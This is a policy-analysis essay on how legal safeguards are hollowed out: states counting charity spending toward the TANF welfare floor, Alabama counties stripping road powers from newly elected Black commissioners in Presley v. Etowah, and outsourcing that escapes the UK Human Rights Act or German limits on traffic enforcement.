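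The 1996 law partly addresses this problem. Under its "new spending" test, spending on a state programme from outside the old welfare system counts only to the extent that it exceeds the 1995 level, so a state cannot count the whole of a tax credit it was already paying in 1995. But a programme that began in 2001 has a baseline of zero, so a state can start counting all of it years later without spending anything extra. The test is also hard to audit. Brown recalled that one state archived its spending data after five years, which made it difficult to check a claim against 1995, especially if the state kept changing the programmes it counted.

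Between 2006 and 2008, HHS widened the category further by letting states count spending on the marriage and pregnancy purposes even when it did not go to needy families. Reported state spending rose from $12.2 billion to $13.7 billion over those years, and Brown attributed much of the growth to the newly allowed areas. In 2008 HHS restricted this exception to specified marriage and fatherhood activities.

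### How reported effort can hold steady while spending falls

Suppose a state spent $125 million on welfare in 1994. Its floor, at 80 per cent, is $100 million, and its welfare budget is exactly that amount. Food banks in the state spend another $25 million on eligible families. The state also runs a $15 million pre-school programme for these families, which it set up in 2001 and has never counted toward the floor. In the second year, the state signs an agreement with the food banks, counts their $25 million and cuts its welfare budget by the same amount. In the third year, it counts the pre-school programme too and cuts the welfare budget by another $15 million.

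| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State welfare budget | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Food bank spending counted | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Pre-school spending counted | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Effort reported to Washington** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| State spending on eligible families, counted or not | 115 | 90 | 75 |
| State and food bank spending together | 140 | 115 | 100 |

The state pays no penalty in any year, although its own spending on these families has fallen by $40 million, or about 35 per cent. Inflation also reduces what the money buys. If prices have doubled since 1994, the remaining $60 million welfare budget buys what $30 million did then, compared with an original budget of $125 million.

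An official from one state told GAO, for its 2016 report, that the state had done what happens in the second year of the example. To save its own money, it had reduced its general funding for TANF-related services and filled the gap by counting private spending on existing community programmes. GAO did not measure how common this was, and other states may have added charity spending to their reports without cutting their own.

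### Reporting more than the minimum

States have a reason to report spending even when they are already above the floor. Federal law nominally requires half of the families receiving assistance, and 90 per cent of two-parent families, to take part in work activities. Congress softened this with a caseload reduction credit, which lowers a state's target by one percentage point for each one per cent fall in its caseload since a base year. A 1999 HHS regulation added a credit for spending above the required minimum. A formula converts the excess into a number of families and subtracts them from the current caseload, which increases the state's caseload reduction credit.

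For example, a state that had 10,000 families on its rolls in the base year and has 9,000 now gets a credit of 10 points, which lowers its target from 50 to 40 per cent. If the formula treats the state's excess spending as supporting 2,000 of those families, the counted caseload drops to 7,000. The credit rises to 30 points and the target falls to 20 per cent, although no additional parent has found work. The excess can include the value of donated food, so a food bank's work can reduce the number of parents the state has to place in work activities.

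The extra claims can also lower the spending floor, because a state that meets its work target has to spend only 75 per cent of the 1994 amount instead of 80 per cent. Across all states, the difference is almost $690 million a year.

In 2009, 45 states met the overall work target, and 16 of them would have failed without the credit for excess spending. Brown cautioned that GAO had not determined whether the excess was new spending or existing spending that states had not previously reported. The credit has since become much less important. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2026), only two jurisdictions relied on it in 2020, because caseloads had fallen enough that most no longer needed it. In 2023, the overall target was zero in 41 jurisdictions.

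### The states' case

All of this is lawful. HHS regulations authorised the private claims, and the stated purpose of the 1996 law is to give states more flexibility. The claims have also helped states obtain federal money. After the financial crisis, Congress created a temporary emergency fund to help states with rising caseloads and certain kinds of aid, and 17 states counted private spending to qualify for it in 2010. Without these claims, a state with collapsing tax revenue might have had to forgo the funds when families most needed them.

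Of the 25 states that answered GAO's question in 2015, 18 also said that supporting useful partnerships was an important reason for counting outside spending, more than cited any other reason. This argument is weak. HHS replied that states could have such partnerships without counting the spending, and officials in all three states that GAO interviewed said their partnerships had existed before they began to count it.

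Their warning about the consequences of a ban is more persuasive. GAO asked 25 states what they would do if they could no longer count private spending. Eight said they were very or extremely likely to look for existing state spending they had not yet counted, five to cut services elsewhere, and only two to increase their own spending. HHS argued instead in 2023 that states would be more likely to put in additional money. The officials surveyed had an interest in keeping the option, but their answers suggest that a ban would mainly lead states to count other existing spending instead.

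Most states report spending well above the minimum. Together, states report about $15 billion a year, more than the $13.7 billion they spent in 1994, and some could stop counting charities' spending and still comply. After inflation, however, the $15 billion is worth only about 55 per cent of what they spent in 1994, even though it includes everything states have added to the count.

The fall in caseloads might justify lower cash spending under the justification test set out earlier, but it does not justify counting a charity's money as the state's. Congress can openly change the 1994 benchmark if it is no longer sensible.

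### Attempts at repair

Congress has twice tightened the work rules without changing the spending floor. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 closed one gap by moving the base year for the caseload credit from 1995 to 2005, so states could no longer use the steep declines of the late 1990s. Only one state had used the excess-spending credit before the change took effect in 2007, but 22 relied on it that year. The reform also helped to open another gap, because HHS wrote the private-spending policy into the regulations implementing the Act.

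In its budgets for 2015 and 2016, the Obama administration asked Congress to ban private claims, and a 2015 House bill would have phased them out. Neither became law.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 moved the base year again, to 2015, with effect from October 2025. It also addressed what Congress called the "small checks scheme", in which some states had been sending token payments, often about $10 a month, to working parents who were not otherwise on welfare, so as to count them as recipients with jobs. The Act excludes families who receive less than $35 a month from that count. It did not change the 1994 baseline, the lack of inflation adjustment or states' ability to count private spending toward the floor.

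In October 2023, HHS proposed a rule that would have stopped states from counting cash and in-kind contributions from non-governmental bodies, while still letting them count spending by counties and other public agencies. HHS argued that this was the best reading of "by the State". The textual argument is strong, but the department had followed the opposite reading for nearly twenty years. The same package would also have barred states from treating families above twice the poverty line as needy and required better evidence that spending served TANF's purposes.

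That evidence requirement drew much of the opposition, because it could have stopped states from funding pregnancy resource centres, which counsel women who are already pregnant. In January 2024 the House passed a bill to block it. Members had also told HHS that the rule exceeded the department's statutory authority, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *HHS Finally Withdraws Reckless TANF Rulemaking* (2025). The same committee had included a ban on private claims in its draft legislation in 2015. HHS withdrew the whole package, including the ban on private claims, on 14 January 2025 (Administration for Children and Families, *Strengthening Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) as a Safety Net*, 2025).

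HHS still lacks the information to police the floor closely. In its 2024 report, GAO found that seven of the 31 states that owed written explanations of certain spending for 2022 had omitted them or left them incomplete. Current law limits the information HHS can demand, so GAO advised Congress to consider giving the department power to collect more.

In April 2026 HHS proposed regulations to carry out the 2023 Act. The Administration for Children and Families' *Work Participation Rate Calculation Changes* (2026) would apply the new base year and the $35 limit, but would not change the private claims or the credit for excess spending. About five states still use the small payments, and the agency notes that they could raise them to $35. It also expects that some states may report more spending of their own to offset the new base year, as states did after the 2005 change.

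## Alabama road commissioners: removing powers from a protected office

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states and localities with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing a voting rule. HHS, by contrast, checks the welfare floor after a state has spent its money. Advance approval made Section 5 much harder to evade than the wetlands pledge or the welfare rule. However, in a 1992 case from two Alabama counties, the Supreme Court held that Section 5 protected the election of an official but not the powers of the office.

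### A floor that required approval in advance

Congress had found that lawsuits alone did not work, because they were slow and southern officials replaced each device for keeping Black citizens from voting that a court struck down. Section 5 instead barred a covered state or county from enforcing any new "standard, practice, or procedure with respect to voting" until it had cleared the change with the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or with a three-judge federal court in Washington. The state or county had the burden of proving that the change had no discriminatory purpose or effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965 at 60 Years* (2025) lists nine states, most of them southern, and parts of six others that the rule still covered in 2013.

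Under *Beer v. United States* (1976), a change had a discriminatory effect if it was retrogressive, meaning that it would leave minority voters "worse off than they had been before the change." Each place was therefore compared with its own past. A county that redrew its map so that Black voters could elect one commissioner instead of two would normally have failed, but a county that went from none to one would have passed the effect test, even if a fairer map would have given them two.

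The protected category was voting, which the Act defines as "all action necessary to make a vote effective." Justice John Paul Stevens recounted in his dissent in *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1992) that federal courts at first read this narrowly, and that covered governments submitted only 323 changes in the first five years. The Supreme Court read it more broadly in *Allen v. State Board of Elections* (1969), applying Section 5 to new rules for write-in votes and independent candidates, to a switch from district to county-wide elections, and to a law that replaced an elected official with an appointed one. It also held that even minor changes needed approval. By 1991 the Justice Department was processing about 17,000 changes a year and blocking fewer than one in a hundred.

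### What the two counties did

An Alabama county commission's main job is to build and repair roads. In Etowah County, four commissioners each ran a road district with its own workshop, equipment and crew. The commission voted on how to divide the road money among the districts, and each commissioner decided how to spend his district's share. The whole county voted for every seat, which diluted the votes of Black residents.

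A lawsuit over that electoral system ended in 1986 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The decree enlarged the commission to six members, each of whom would eventually represent a single district, and gave the new members the same duties as the existing four. In December 1986 voters in the two new districts elected Lawrence Presley, the county's first Black commissioner in recent history, and a white commissioner named Williams.

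On 25 August 1987 the commission passed two resolutions, each by four votes to two. The road supervision resolution left the workshops with the four holdovers and gave them joint charge of every road in the county, including those in the new districts. It assigned Presley to look after the county courthouse and Williams the engineering department. The common fund resolution put road money in a single account for the whole county instead of dividing it among districts, so that the full commission would set priorities. But it let each holdover keep control of his district's unspent money, and it required the four existing workshops to do all of the following year's maintenance. Presley had his seat and one of six votes, but he lacked the power over his own district's roads that a commissioner had traditionally held.

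In Russell County, three rural commissioners had run their road districts in much the same way. After one commissioner was indicted for corruption in road operations, the commission voted in May 1979 to hand all road work to the county engineer, whom the commission appoints. The state legislature confirmed this "unit system" in a statute that July. At the time, the whole county elected every commissioner. A consent decree introduced single-member districts in 1985. Voters elected Ed Peter Mack and Nathaniel Gosha, the county's first Black commissioners in modern times, in 1986, seven years after the commissioners had lost their road powers.

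Neither county had asked for preclearance. The three Black commissioners sued in 1989, and a three-judge federal court devised a test under which a transfer of power needed preclearance only if it was significant and the officials who gained and lost power answered to substantially different groups of voters.

| Change | Who gained the power | Lower court | Supreme Court majority | Stevens's dissent |
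|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etowah road supervision, 1987 | The four holdovers | Needed approval, since officials answerable to only two thirds of voters now controlled all the roads | Did not rule on it | Needed approval |
| Etowah common fund, 1987 | The full commission | Exempt, as minor beside the power to divide the budget | Exempt | Needed approval |
| Russell unit system, 1979 | The appointed engineer | Exempt, because the commissioners and the engineer all answered to the whole county | Exempt | Needed approval, but only under the broader of his two tests |

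Etowah County did not appeal the ruling on its road supervision resolution and later repealed the resolution, so only the common fund and the unit system reached the Supreme Court. Myron Thompson, one of the three lower-court judges, thought his colleagues had misjudged the common fund. He wrote that the division of money among districts had never been contentious in Etowah. In his view, a commissioner's real authority was in deciding how to use the money afterwards, and the two resolutions together gave that authority to the holdovers alone.

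### The majority's objection: where to draw the line

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six of the nine justices on 27 January 1992, sorted the Court's earlier cases into four groups: how people vote, who can stand for office, who can vote for a given office, and which offices are elective. Neither Alabama change belonged to any of them, because voters in both counties still elected the same commissioners in the same way. Kennedy did not consider how much power had moved or in which direction. He noted that Congress had written "with respect to voting," not "with respect to governance."

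Kennedy's main concern was that no workable rule could cover these transfers without also covering the ordinary business of government. The commissioners argued that a vote is worth less when the person elected can do less. Kennedy replied that money also determines what an official can do, so on this reasoning a budget that cut one official's funds would be a voting change. *Allen* had ruled out an exemption for minor changes, and a covered government had to submit every voting change with a potential for discrimination. If some budgets were voting changes, in practice every covered state, county and town would have to send its annual budget to Washington. New committee assignments would raise the same problem, as would a state law altering mayors' powers.

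The commissioners' own lawyer, Edward Still, had made this objection harder to answer at the Supreme Court oral argument in *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1991). He imagined a county that cuts its sheriff's budget from $10 million to $1 million just after voters elect a Black sheriff, and said such a cut would surely need approval. The justices pressed him for a rule that would cover this cut but not routine budgets, and he eventually conceded that the rule would have to cover all budgets.

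Kennedy also distinguished these cases from the one in *Allen* where a Mississippi law made an elected post appointive. In Mississippi, he wrote, citizens could no longer elect an officer they used to elect. Russell County's voters still elected their commissioners, who appointed the engineer and set the engineer's budget. He left open whether a county could strip an office of its powers so completely that the change became "a de facto replacement of an elective office with an appointive one."

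### The government's line and the dissent

The federal government supported the commissioners. The Justice Department's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae*, filed in April 1991, argued that Section 5 covered any transfer of decision-making power to or from an elected official, however small, except for housekeeping and ceremonial duties. The department also rejected the lower court's exemption for officials who answer to the same voters. In 1990, for example, San Patricio County in Texas tried to move voter registration from the county clerk to the tax assessor. The whole county elected both officials, so the lower court would have exempted the transfer. The department investigated and found that the county was punishing the clerk for cooperating with a federal review of another voting change.

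At oral argument, the government's lawyer, Robert Long, said that a commission exercises its own power to make policy when it cuts an official's funds, but transfers power when it gives the official's decisions to someone else. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that a county could then take all of an official's funds without approval, but not "one iota of his theoretical authority." Long agreed that this was the distinction. In his opinion, Kennedy called it unprincipled because both methods reduce the official's power.

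Stevens, joined by Justices White and Blackmun, thought the Act's history was a better guide than hypothetical budgets. Congress had renewed Section 5 in 1970, 1975 and 1982, and a Senate report on the 1982 renewal listed replacing elected officials with appointed ones as one way to cancel out new Black votes. Stevens argued that turning an elected official into a figurehead has the same practical effect. Until then, federal courts had agreed that Section 5 could cover transfers of power. The department had blocked at least eight such transfers since 1975 and approved many others, and Stevens found no evidence that this had burdened local governments.

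He offered a narrow test and a broad one. Under the narrow test, a county would need approval to reallocate an elected office's powers after a Black candidate had won and after a consent decree intended to give Black voters a chance of representation. That covered Etowah but not Russell. The broad test covered any transfer of power from an elected district representative to an official or group that the majority controls, so it included both counties.

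### Which side had the better case

Kennedy's objection is strong against both the government's theory and Stevens's broad test. The counties' lawyer, Paul Smith, gave an even better example than the budget. He described a state that requires every high school to teach four years of science. The requirement takes a decision away from local school districts, some of which have a larger share of Black residents than the state as a whole. A strict retrogression test, which looks only at effect, would forbid the change because it weakens Black voters' influence over the curriculum. Earlier in the argument, Long told the justices that the department could consider a government's legitimate policy reasons. This would avoid absurd results, but federal officials would then be judging the merits of a state's school policy.

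Smith also pointed out that Section 5 had no time limit, so a ruling for the commissioners would have exposed every unsubmitted transfer since 1964 to challenge. He guessed that there were tens of thousands of these a year. The government's evidence was no better, because although the department could process 17,000 submissions a year, Long could not tell the justices how many of them involved transfers of authority.

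The objection has much less force against Stevens's narrow test. Officials could check both of its conditions by looking at dates, and it would not affect most reorganisations. Kennedy's opinion does not discuss it. Its main weakness is that officials could avoid it by acting early. Smith told the justices that something similar had happened in *Hardy v. Wallace* (1985), in which an outgoing white delegation of Alabama legislators gave up its power to appoint a local racing commission before its successors took office. A county could also avoid the test by cutting a new commissioner's budget while leaving his formal powers intact.

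The majority's own rule does not entirely avoid the problem either. If some transfers of power amount to abolishing an elected office, a court will eventually have to decide how much power an office can lose before it is effectively abolished. Kennedy limited the problem to extreme cases, which helps in practice, but he gave no guidance for deciding them.

The two counties seem quite different under the justification test applied to the earlier cases. Russell County had a corruption case to respond to. The Justice Department said in its brief that it had approved all of the more than 40 similar switches to unit road systems submitted in the previous two years, so it would probably have approved Russell's if asked. Some doubt remains, because Still told the Court that nearby places had already been forced to adopt single-member districts by 1979, and Russell's officials could see that the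 same would happen to them.

Etowah County had a respectable argument for the common fund. The department itself accepted that commissioners who represent single districts may think more narrowly than those elected by the whole county, which could be a reason to pool the money. But this does not explain why the holdovers kept their old funds and workshops, or why the two newcomers were the only members without a road to supervise.

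Section 5 would have made the county answer those questions before the resolutions took effect. Kennedy stressed that the commissioners could still use other laws against discrimination, and some of their claims were pending when he wrote. But the ruling removed the main advantage Congress had given them, because in an ordinary constitutional suit they would have to prove that the county meant to discriminate, and the transfer could stay in force while they tried.

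### Protecting an office without its powers

Etowah County did the reverse of reclassification. It kept the elected office of commissioner but moved the job's substantive powers elsewhere. By the measure that mattered under Section 5, protection had improved, because Black voters in Etowah had gone from having no commissioner of their choice to having one, but that measure did not account for the commissioner's powers.

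Any floor that names an office or a signature but not its powers has the same gap. Suppose a rule requires a caseworker to approve every AI-recommended decision to stop someone's benefits. The agency could keep the caseworker and the signature, but give a technical team the sole power to override the system, or require a supervisor's consent before the caseworker can disagree with it. Either change would look like an internal reorganisation, as the common fund did. The caseworker's approval would then be nominal, which is also the worry about clinicians who sign AI-assisted refusals of medical treatment.

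Listing an official's protected powers as they stood on a fixed date would be safer than forbidding every reduction in authority. The list could include the power to see the evidence, to decide differently and to stop the system. A judge could then compare two lists instead of estimating the official's influence. Agencies change their software, staffing and procedures all the time, so a court would have Kennedy's reasons for reading a ban on every reduction narrowly. An exemption for trivial changes would also help. There was none under *Allen*, so Kennedy could not treat large transfers of power as voting changes without including small ones.

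The budget problem is harder because an official can keep all the listed powers and still lose the time to use them if the agency doubles the caseload or halves the staff. A model clause on human authority would need to protect some resources as well as powers, without freezing every budget.

### *Shelby County* and the attempts at restoration

Section 5 no longer applies to nearly all of the governments it once covered. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which governments needed preclearance. The formula used registration and turnout figures from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Court held that current conditions did not justify treating states differently on that basis. Section 5, the definition of voting and the retrogression test all remain in law, but preclearance now applies only where a court has ordered it for a particular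 place. Old data had a more drastic effect here than in welfare, where an outdated baseline let the floor sink gradually.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the system in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, according to Democracy Docket's *How Democrats are fighting back after Callais*. In March 2026 Senators Dick Durbin and Raphael Warnock proposed a new version as an amendment to an unrelated bill about veterans. The text, the U.S. Senate's *John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act of 2026* (2026), would replace the old formula with a count of recent violations:

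- The bill would cover a whole state for ten years if it had 15 voting rights violations in the previous 25 years, or ten if the state government itself had committed at least one.
- A county or city would come under the rule on its own after three violations in the same period.
- Some kinds of change would need approval anywhere in the country, mostly in places with sizeable minority populations. There are seven of these, including new at-large seats, stricter identity requirements and the closure of polling places.

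The seven do not include transferring powers away from an elected official. The bill's retrogression test also keeps the phrase "with respect to voting" and protects citizens' ability to take part in elections and elect the candidates they prefer. Presley's voters had done both. Under this wording, *Presley* would probably still be good law, and a county could repeat what Etowah did without seeking approval.

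The bill's prospects are uncertain. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed a different part of the Act, Section 2, which lets voters challenge electoral maps that dilute minority votes. Legal experts told Roll Call that the decision also appears to limit what Congress can do to restore protection in redistricting (*redistricting decision hamstrings potential congressional response*, 2026). After the Democrats won the House in November, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to move the bill (Rivas, *Hakeem Jeffries pledges to pursue voting rights agenda*, 2026). The party will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster (News From The States, *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be's to-do list*, 2026). If it passed Congress, the bill would still need the president's signature, or enough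 votes in both chambers to override a veto.

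## British care homes and German traffic fines: moving public functions to contractors

Etowah County kept road powers from its new commissioners by giving those powers to other officials. Outsourcing moves public work outside the government, to a private firm under contract. In *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010), the American legal scholar Jon Michaels uses the term "workarounds" for contracts that let an agency reach a policy goal it could not lawfully reach with its own staff, or could reach only with much more difficulty.

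Most contracting is simply meant to save money. Firms have a reason to cut costs and improve the service when they can lose the contract to a rival. They can also promote good employees and dismiss bad ones more easily than a government department. These gains depend on competition, and specialised contractors sometimes face very little. Critics mostly worry that a firm will overcharge or do poor work if officials fail to supervise it. Supporters and critics alike tend to assume that a contract changes who delivers a service without changing the policy.

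In a workaround, the agency escapes control by the legislature, the courts, later administrations or the voters, even though the contractor may obey the law and do exactly what the agency wants. Michaels imagines that the Department of Homeland Security wants to search personal data for information about particular suspects. Federal privacy laws restrict what its officials may collect without a court's permission, but Congress passed most of these laws before agencies relied on contractors for such work, and they largely do not cover private data brokers. The department therefore hires a broker to gather the data and deliver either the data or a finished analysis. The government then holds information that its own staff could not have gathered, although no official has broken the law and Congress has not changed it.

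This example is hypothetical, but Michaels's example from welfare is closer to actual practice. The American welfare law of 1996, which set the spending floor that states later met with charities' money, also let religious organisations compete for contracts to run social services. The Constitution limits how far public employees can bring religion into such services. Courts do not always apply constitutional limits to contractors, so a state may be able to pay for a religious programme that it could not run itself. Congress approved these contracts, but Michaels still counts them as a possible workaround because Congress cannot exempt the government from the Constitution.

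Michaels acknowledges that nobody has measured how common workarounds are. He also does not require proof of intent. An agency can hire a firm purely to save money and still leave the people it serves with fewer rights, as happened to residents of British care homes.

### A care home outside the Human Rights Act

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. A city council is a public authority in everything it does. Parliament expected private bodies to do some public work, so section 6 of the Act also covers "any person certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". The Human Rights Law Centre's *UK House of Lords Considers Meaning of ‘Public Authority’* sets out this wording and an exception to it, which applies if "the nature of the act is private". A company that runs a prison, for example,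 would have to respect the Convention in how it treats prisoners but not when it buys office furniture.

*YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007) tested how far this went. The National Assistance Act 1948 required the council to arrange accommodation for a woman known in court as YL, and it placed her in a home run by a private healthcare company. According to LawTeacher's *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2019), the council paid most of the cost, her family paid a top-up fee, and the National Health Service paid for her nursing. After allegations about her family's conduct during visits, the company proposed to move her elsewhere and gave her notice to leave.

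YL argued that this would violate Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life and the home. She could have made that argument directly if the council had run the home, but because a company ran it, she first had to show that the company was performing a public function.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. According to Legal Action Group's *R (YL) v Birmingham CC*, the majority's two main reasons were that the council had not delegated its statutory function to the company and that providing accommodation in a care home was not intrinsically governmental. Lords Scott, Mance and Neuberger thus distinguished arranging care from providing it. The council had a legal duty to arrange YL's care and remained bound by the Act when it did so. The company provided the care under a commercial contract, much as it might for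 a customer who paid her own fees.

The majority had a reasonable concern about how many contractors would count as public authorities. Councils also buy food, vehicles and legal advice with public money, and nobody thinks this makes every supplier a public authority. But the distinction did little to help YL, because the company decided whether she could stay. The council could fully respect her rights in arranging her care and still have no legal power to ensure that she kept her room.

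Lord Bingham and Lady Hale dissented. Bingham reasoned that the state had accepted responsibility for housing and caring for people who could not look after themselves, and that it did not matter whether it used its own homes or private ones to do so. He thought Parliament had written the clause on public functions with such arrangements in mind. Hale gave weight to the public responsibility, the public money, and the close connection between the service and the rights at stake.

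The dissenters' reading suits the purpose of the clause better. The more governments outsource a kind of work, the harder it is to show that the work is intrinsically governmental, because people get used to private firms doing it. Care homes looked like an ordinary business in 2007 partly because councils were already buying so many places in them. If the clause excludes such services, it gives the least protection where outsourcing has gone furthest.

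### Parliament's repairs

Parliament reversed the result for many residents the following year. Under section 145 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008, a private home performed a public function when it accommodated and cared for someone under a contract with a local authority. Disability Rights UK notes that the section did not cover privately funded care. Parliament later replaced section 145 with the broader section 73 of the Care Act 2014, which covers most registered care providers, including those that look after people in their own homes, if a public authority arranges or pays for the care.

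A resident who arranges and pays for her own care still cannot use the Act against the home, although a council-funded resident in the next room can. This follows from the decision to protect people for whom the state has taken responsibility, but eviction would do both residents the same harm.

The other gap is that Parliament declared particular kinds of care to be public functions but did not change the general wording that the House of Lords had interpreted. YL's case therefore still affects other outsourced services. In 2024 a High Court judge held that a private company providing aftercare to a mental health patient was not bound by the Human Rights Act. The Mental Health Act 2025 then extended protection to some publicly arranged mental health care, including aftercare. Parliament has had to fix the problem one service at a time, after people had already lost in court.

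Nothing suggests that Birmingham placed YL in a private home to avoid human rights law. Under the justification test used for the earlier cases, the council could cite ordinary reasons for buying care from a private company. Those reasons explain why it bought the care, but not why she should have lost a right that residents of council homes had. Parliament showed in 2008 that it could let councils outsource care and still preserve that right.

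### German towns and hired traffic officers

The British Act is meant to keep applying when a public function moves to a private body, while Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is meant to keep certain functions from moving at all. Article 33(4) generally reserves the regular exercise of sovereign powers to public servants, who owe the state a special duty of service and loyalty. These powers include giving binding orders and imposing punishments. The word "generally" allows exceptions, but courts read them narrowly.

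Traffic fines test this rule because they combine a sovereign power with routine technical work. Private firms own machines that measure a car's speed and take a photograph, and they employ people who can run them. In 1996 the interior ministers of the German states asked the federal government to change the law so that private firms could pursue parking offences. The federal government replied that it had no objection to private firms recording the facts, but that issuing warnings was core police work and delegating it raised constitutional problems. Parliament never made the change. The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court recounted this history in a ruling quoted in *OLG Frankfurt* (Bergmüller, Winhart and colleagues, 2020), a set of questions to the Bavarian government.

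Some towns in the state of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, obtained similar help through contracts. In April 2017 the Frankfurt court ruled that private individuals could not monitor moving traffic on their own responsibility, but could give technical help if the public authority remained in charge of the proceedings. The state's interior ministry informed the towns of the ruling that June.

One local traffic authority, shared by two municipalities, had already found a different arrangement. The motoring-law journal Verkehrsjurist (2019) prints the court's account of how it worked:

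1. The authority rented a speed-measuring device from a private firm.
2. One of the municipalities also hired a worker from a private company at an hourly rate of €23.12, later €23.58, under the rules for temporary agency staff.
3. The head of the surrounding district appointed the worker as an auxiliary police officer. The worker received the certificate from his employer.
4. He measured drivers' speeds and signed the official record as the responsible officer.
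5. A state office then issued the fines.

In August 2018 he recorded a driver at 56 kilometres an hour where the limit was 50. The driver contested the €10 fine, and a local court acquitted him. Prosecutors appealed to clarify the law, and on 6 November 2019 the Frankfurt court upheld the acquittal.

The judges held that monitoring moving traffic is a core task of the state. An authority can delegate such a power only under a statute that defines what it may transfer, why, how, and under what supervision. It cannot delegate some tasks at all, including core police work. No statute allowed a town to give traffic monitoring to a private firm.

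The court treated the appointment as void, so the worker was legally still a private contractor despite his police title. Hesse's police law lets a mayor appoint the town's own employees as auxiliary officers, but a temporary worker remains the employee of the company that lends him, even when he works in the town's offices and follows its instructions. The district head had no authority to appoint the worker either, because he did not employ him and was not responsible for local traffic monitoring.

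The town combined outsourcing with reclassification. It brought in a private worker who was not authorised to exercise the power and gave him a label that put him in the category of people who were. In the wetlands cases, officials had instead changed a label to take land out of a protected category.

The evidence of intent was unusually strong. The 2017 ruling and the ministry's orders were public, and the court found that the mayor knew the law. He had chosen this arrangement to avoid hiring a public employee, though the town hired one after the case began. The measurement record stated that the device was on loan, which was lawful, but omitted that the man was also on loan. It gave the impression that a municipal officer had taken the reading. The court agreed with the trial judge that this had misled drivers, their lawyers and the courts for a long time.

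### Parking fines and the state's defence

On 3 January 2020 the same court extended its reasoning to parking. The city of Frankfurt had been using temporary workers, paid by the hour and dressed in police uniform, to record parking offences. The court held that the power to punish a parking offence belongs to the state, even though bad parking threatens lives less directly than speeding and officers can spot it without approved measuring devices. Hesse's police law might regulate how someone carried out a delegated task, but it did not authorise the delegation. The court also said it was a criminal offence to deliberately use private workers in police uniform to create a false appearance of lawful police action.

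Hesse's interior minister, Peter Beuth, defended the earlier practice in his answer to Rahn's (2020) question in the state parliament, *Überwachung von Parkverstößen durch private Dienstleister*. The ministry had relied on Bavarian court rulings from the 1990s, under which temporary workers counted as municipal staff if the town fully integrated them and directed their work. The Frankfurt court had itself cited one of those rulings in 2017. The ministry reasoned that an arrangement acceptable for enforcing speed limits must also be acceptable for enforcing parking rules, and it had told towns so when they asked.

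Frankfurt had a better excuse than the mayor in the speeding case, because it was following the supervising ministry's view on a question that no higher court had settled. Rahn suggested that the city might have asked a regional authority to make the appointments because the city could appoint only its own employees. Beuth replied that the law allowed regional authorities to appoint "other persons". The city's motive is therefore uncertain, but in both cases people without the required public status exercised police powers.

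Bavaria's highest court for such cases continued to disagree. In late 2019 it confirmed that a town could use temporary workers to measure speeds or evaluate the results. The company lending them had to give up its right to direct them, and the town had to place them under the head of the responsible department. Their acts then counted as the town's own. The Bavarian government gave this account to Bergmüller and colleagues, adding that private contractors still could not monitor traffic independently.

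Both courts wanted an accountable public authority to make the decision. The Bavarian court looked at who directs the worker, while the Frankfurt court looked at who employs him. Bavaria's approach is more flexible, and a well-supervised temporary worker may measure speeds as carefully as a permanent one. But an outsider can check an employment contract much more easily than how the worker is supervised day to day. The Frankfurt test also takes account of the worker's continuing dependence on a company that wants further business from the town.

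### What happened to the fines

The court held that the town had no right to collect the evidence and that the resulting record could not support a fine. It did not examine whether the speed reading was accurate. It also declared all the district's traffic monitoring since at least 23 March 2017 unlawful, and said the same probably applied to two other municipalities where the man had worked. The case concerned only the driver's €10 fine, but the declaration covered about 17 months before his offence.

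After the parking ruling, the Hessian government ordered an immediate end to the use of temporary workers. It told regional authorities to revoke the workers' appointments and drop all open cases based on their observations. In his reply to Rahn, Beuth did not mention refunds for people who had already paid.

A ministry survey from January 2020 shows how far the practice had spread. More than 40 municipalities reported using temporary workers for parking enforcement, among them Frankfurt, Wiesbaden and Darmstadt. They reported 210 jobs in total:

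168 + 29 + 13 = 210

The figures cover the state's three administrative regions. They include contracts that towns had already ended and count some people more than once, so the actual number of workers was lower. Even so, the practice was common enough that stopping it affected ordinary administration. Wiesbaden's city government ended its work with private contractors after the ruling, according to *Konsequenzen aus dem Urteil des OLG-Frankfurt zur Verkehrsüberwachung durch private Dienstleister* (2020), a motion by the Social Democrats on the city council.

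Cancelling the fines was an effective remedy because it removed the benefit of breaking the rule. A town gains little from cheap staff if their work cannot support a fine, and every driver who is fined has a reason to check who recorded the offence. It also let people who had sped or parked illegally go unpunished, which seems acceptable when the fines are small. Cancelling every decision would be much harder to justify if the authority had been granting benefits or approving medical treatment, because the people the rule protects would lose something they needed.

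### What an official must control when a machine takes the measurement

Hesse replaced its traffic-monitoring rules in 2025. Polizei Hessen's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch örtliche Ordnungsbehörden und Polizeibehörden* (2025), a decree from the interior ministry, does not require officials to measure speeds themselves. It divides the work between the machine, its private supplier and the public authority:

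- **Operating the device:** Only trained auxiliary officers may use it. They need a refresher course every four years, must follow the approved instructions, and must check at the start and end that any special speed-limit signs are clearly visible.
- **Evaluating the evidence:** Employees of the public authority must examine the case files and the measurement record. They may not also own or work for a private traffic-monitoring firm.
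- **Deciding the case:** Only employees of the authority may decide whether and how to pursue an offence.
- **Supplying equipment:** A private firm may provide the device, but its pay may not depend on the results.
- **Handling data:** The firm may not sort the cases first, even to remove photographs that seem too poor to use as evidence. It must lose access to the data once it has returned them, and the authority must keep contractual rights to inspect its work.

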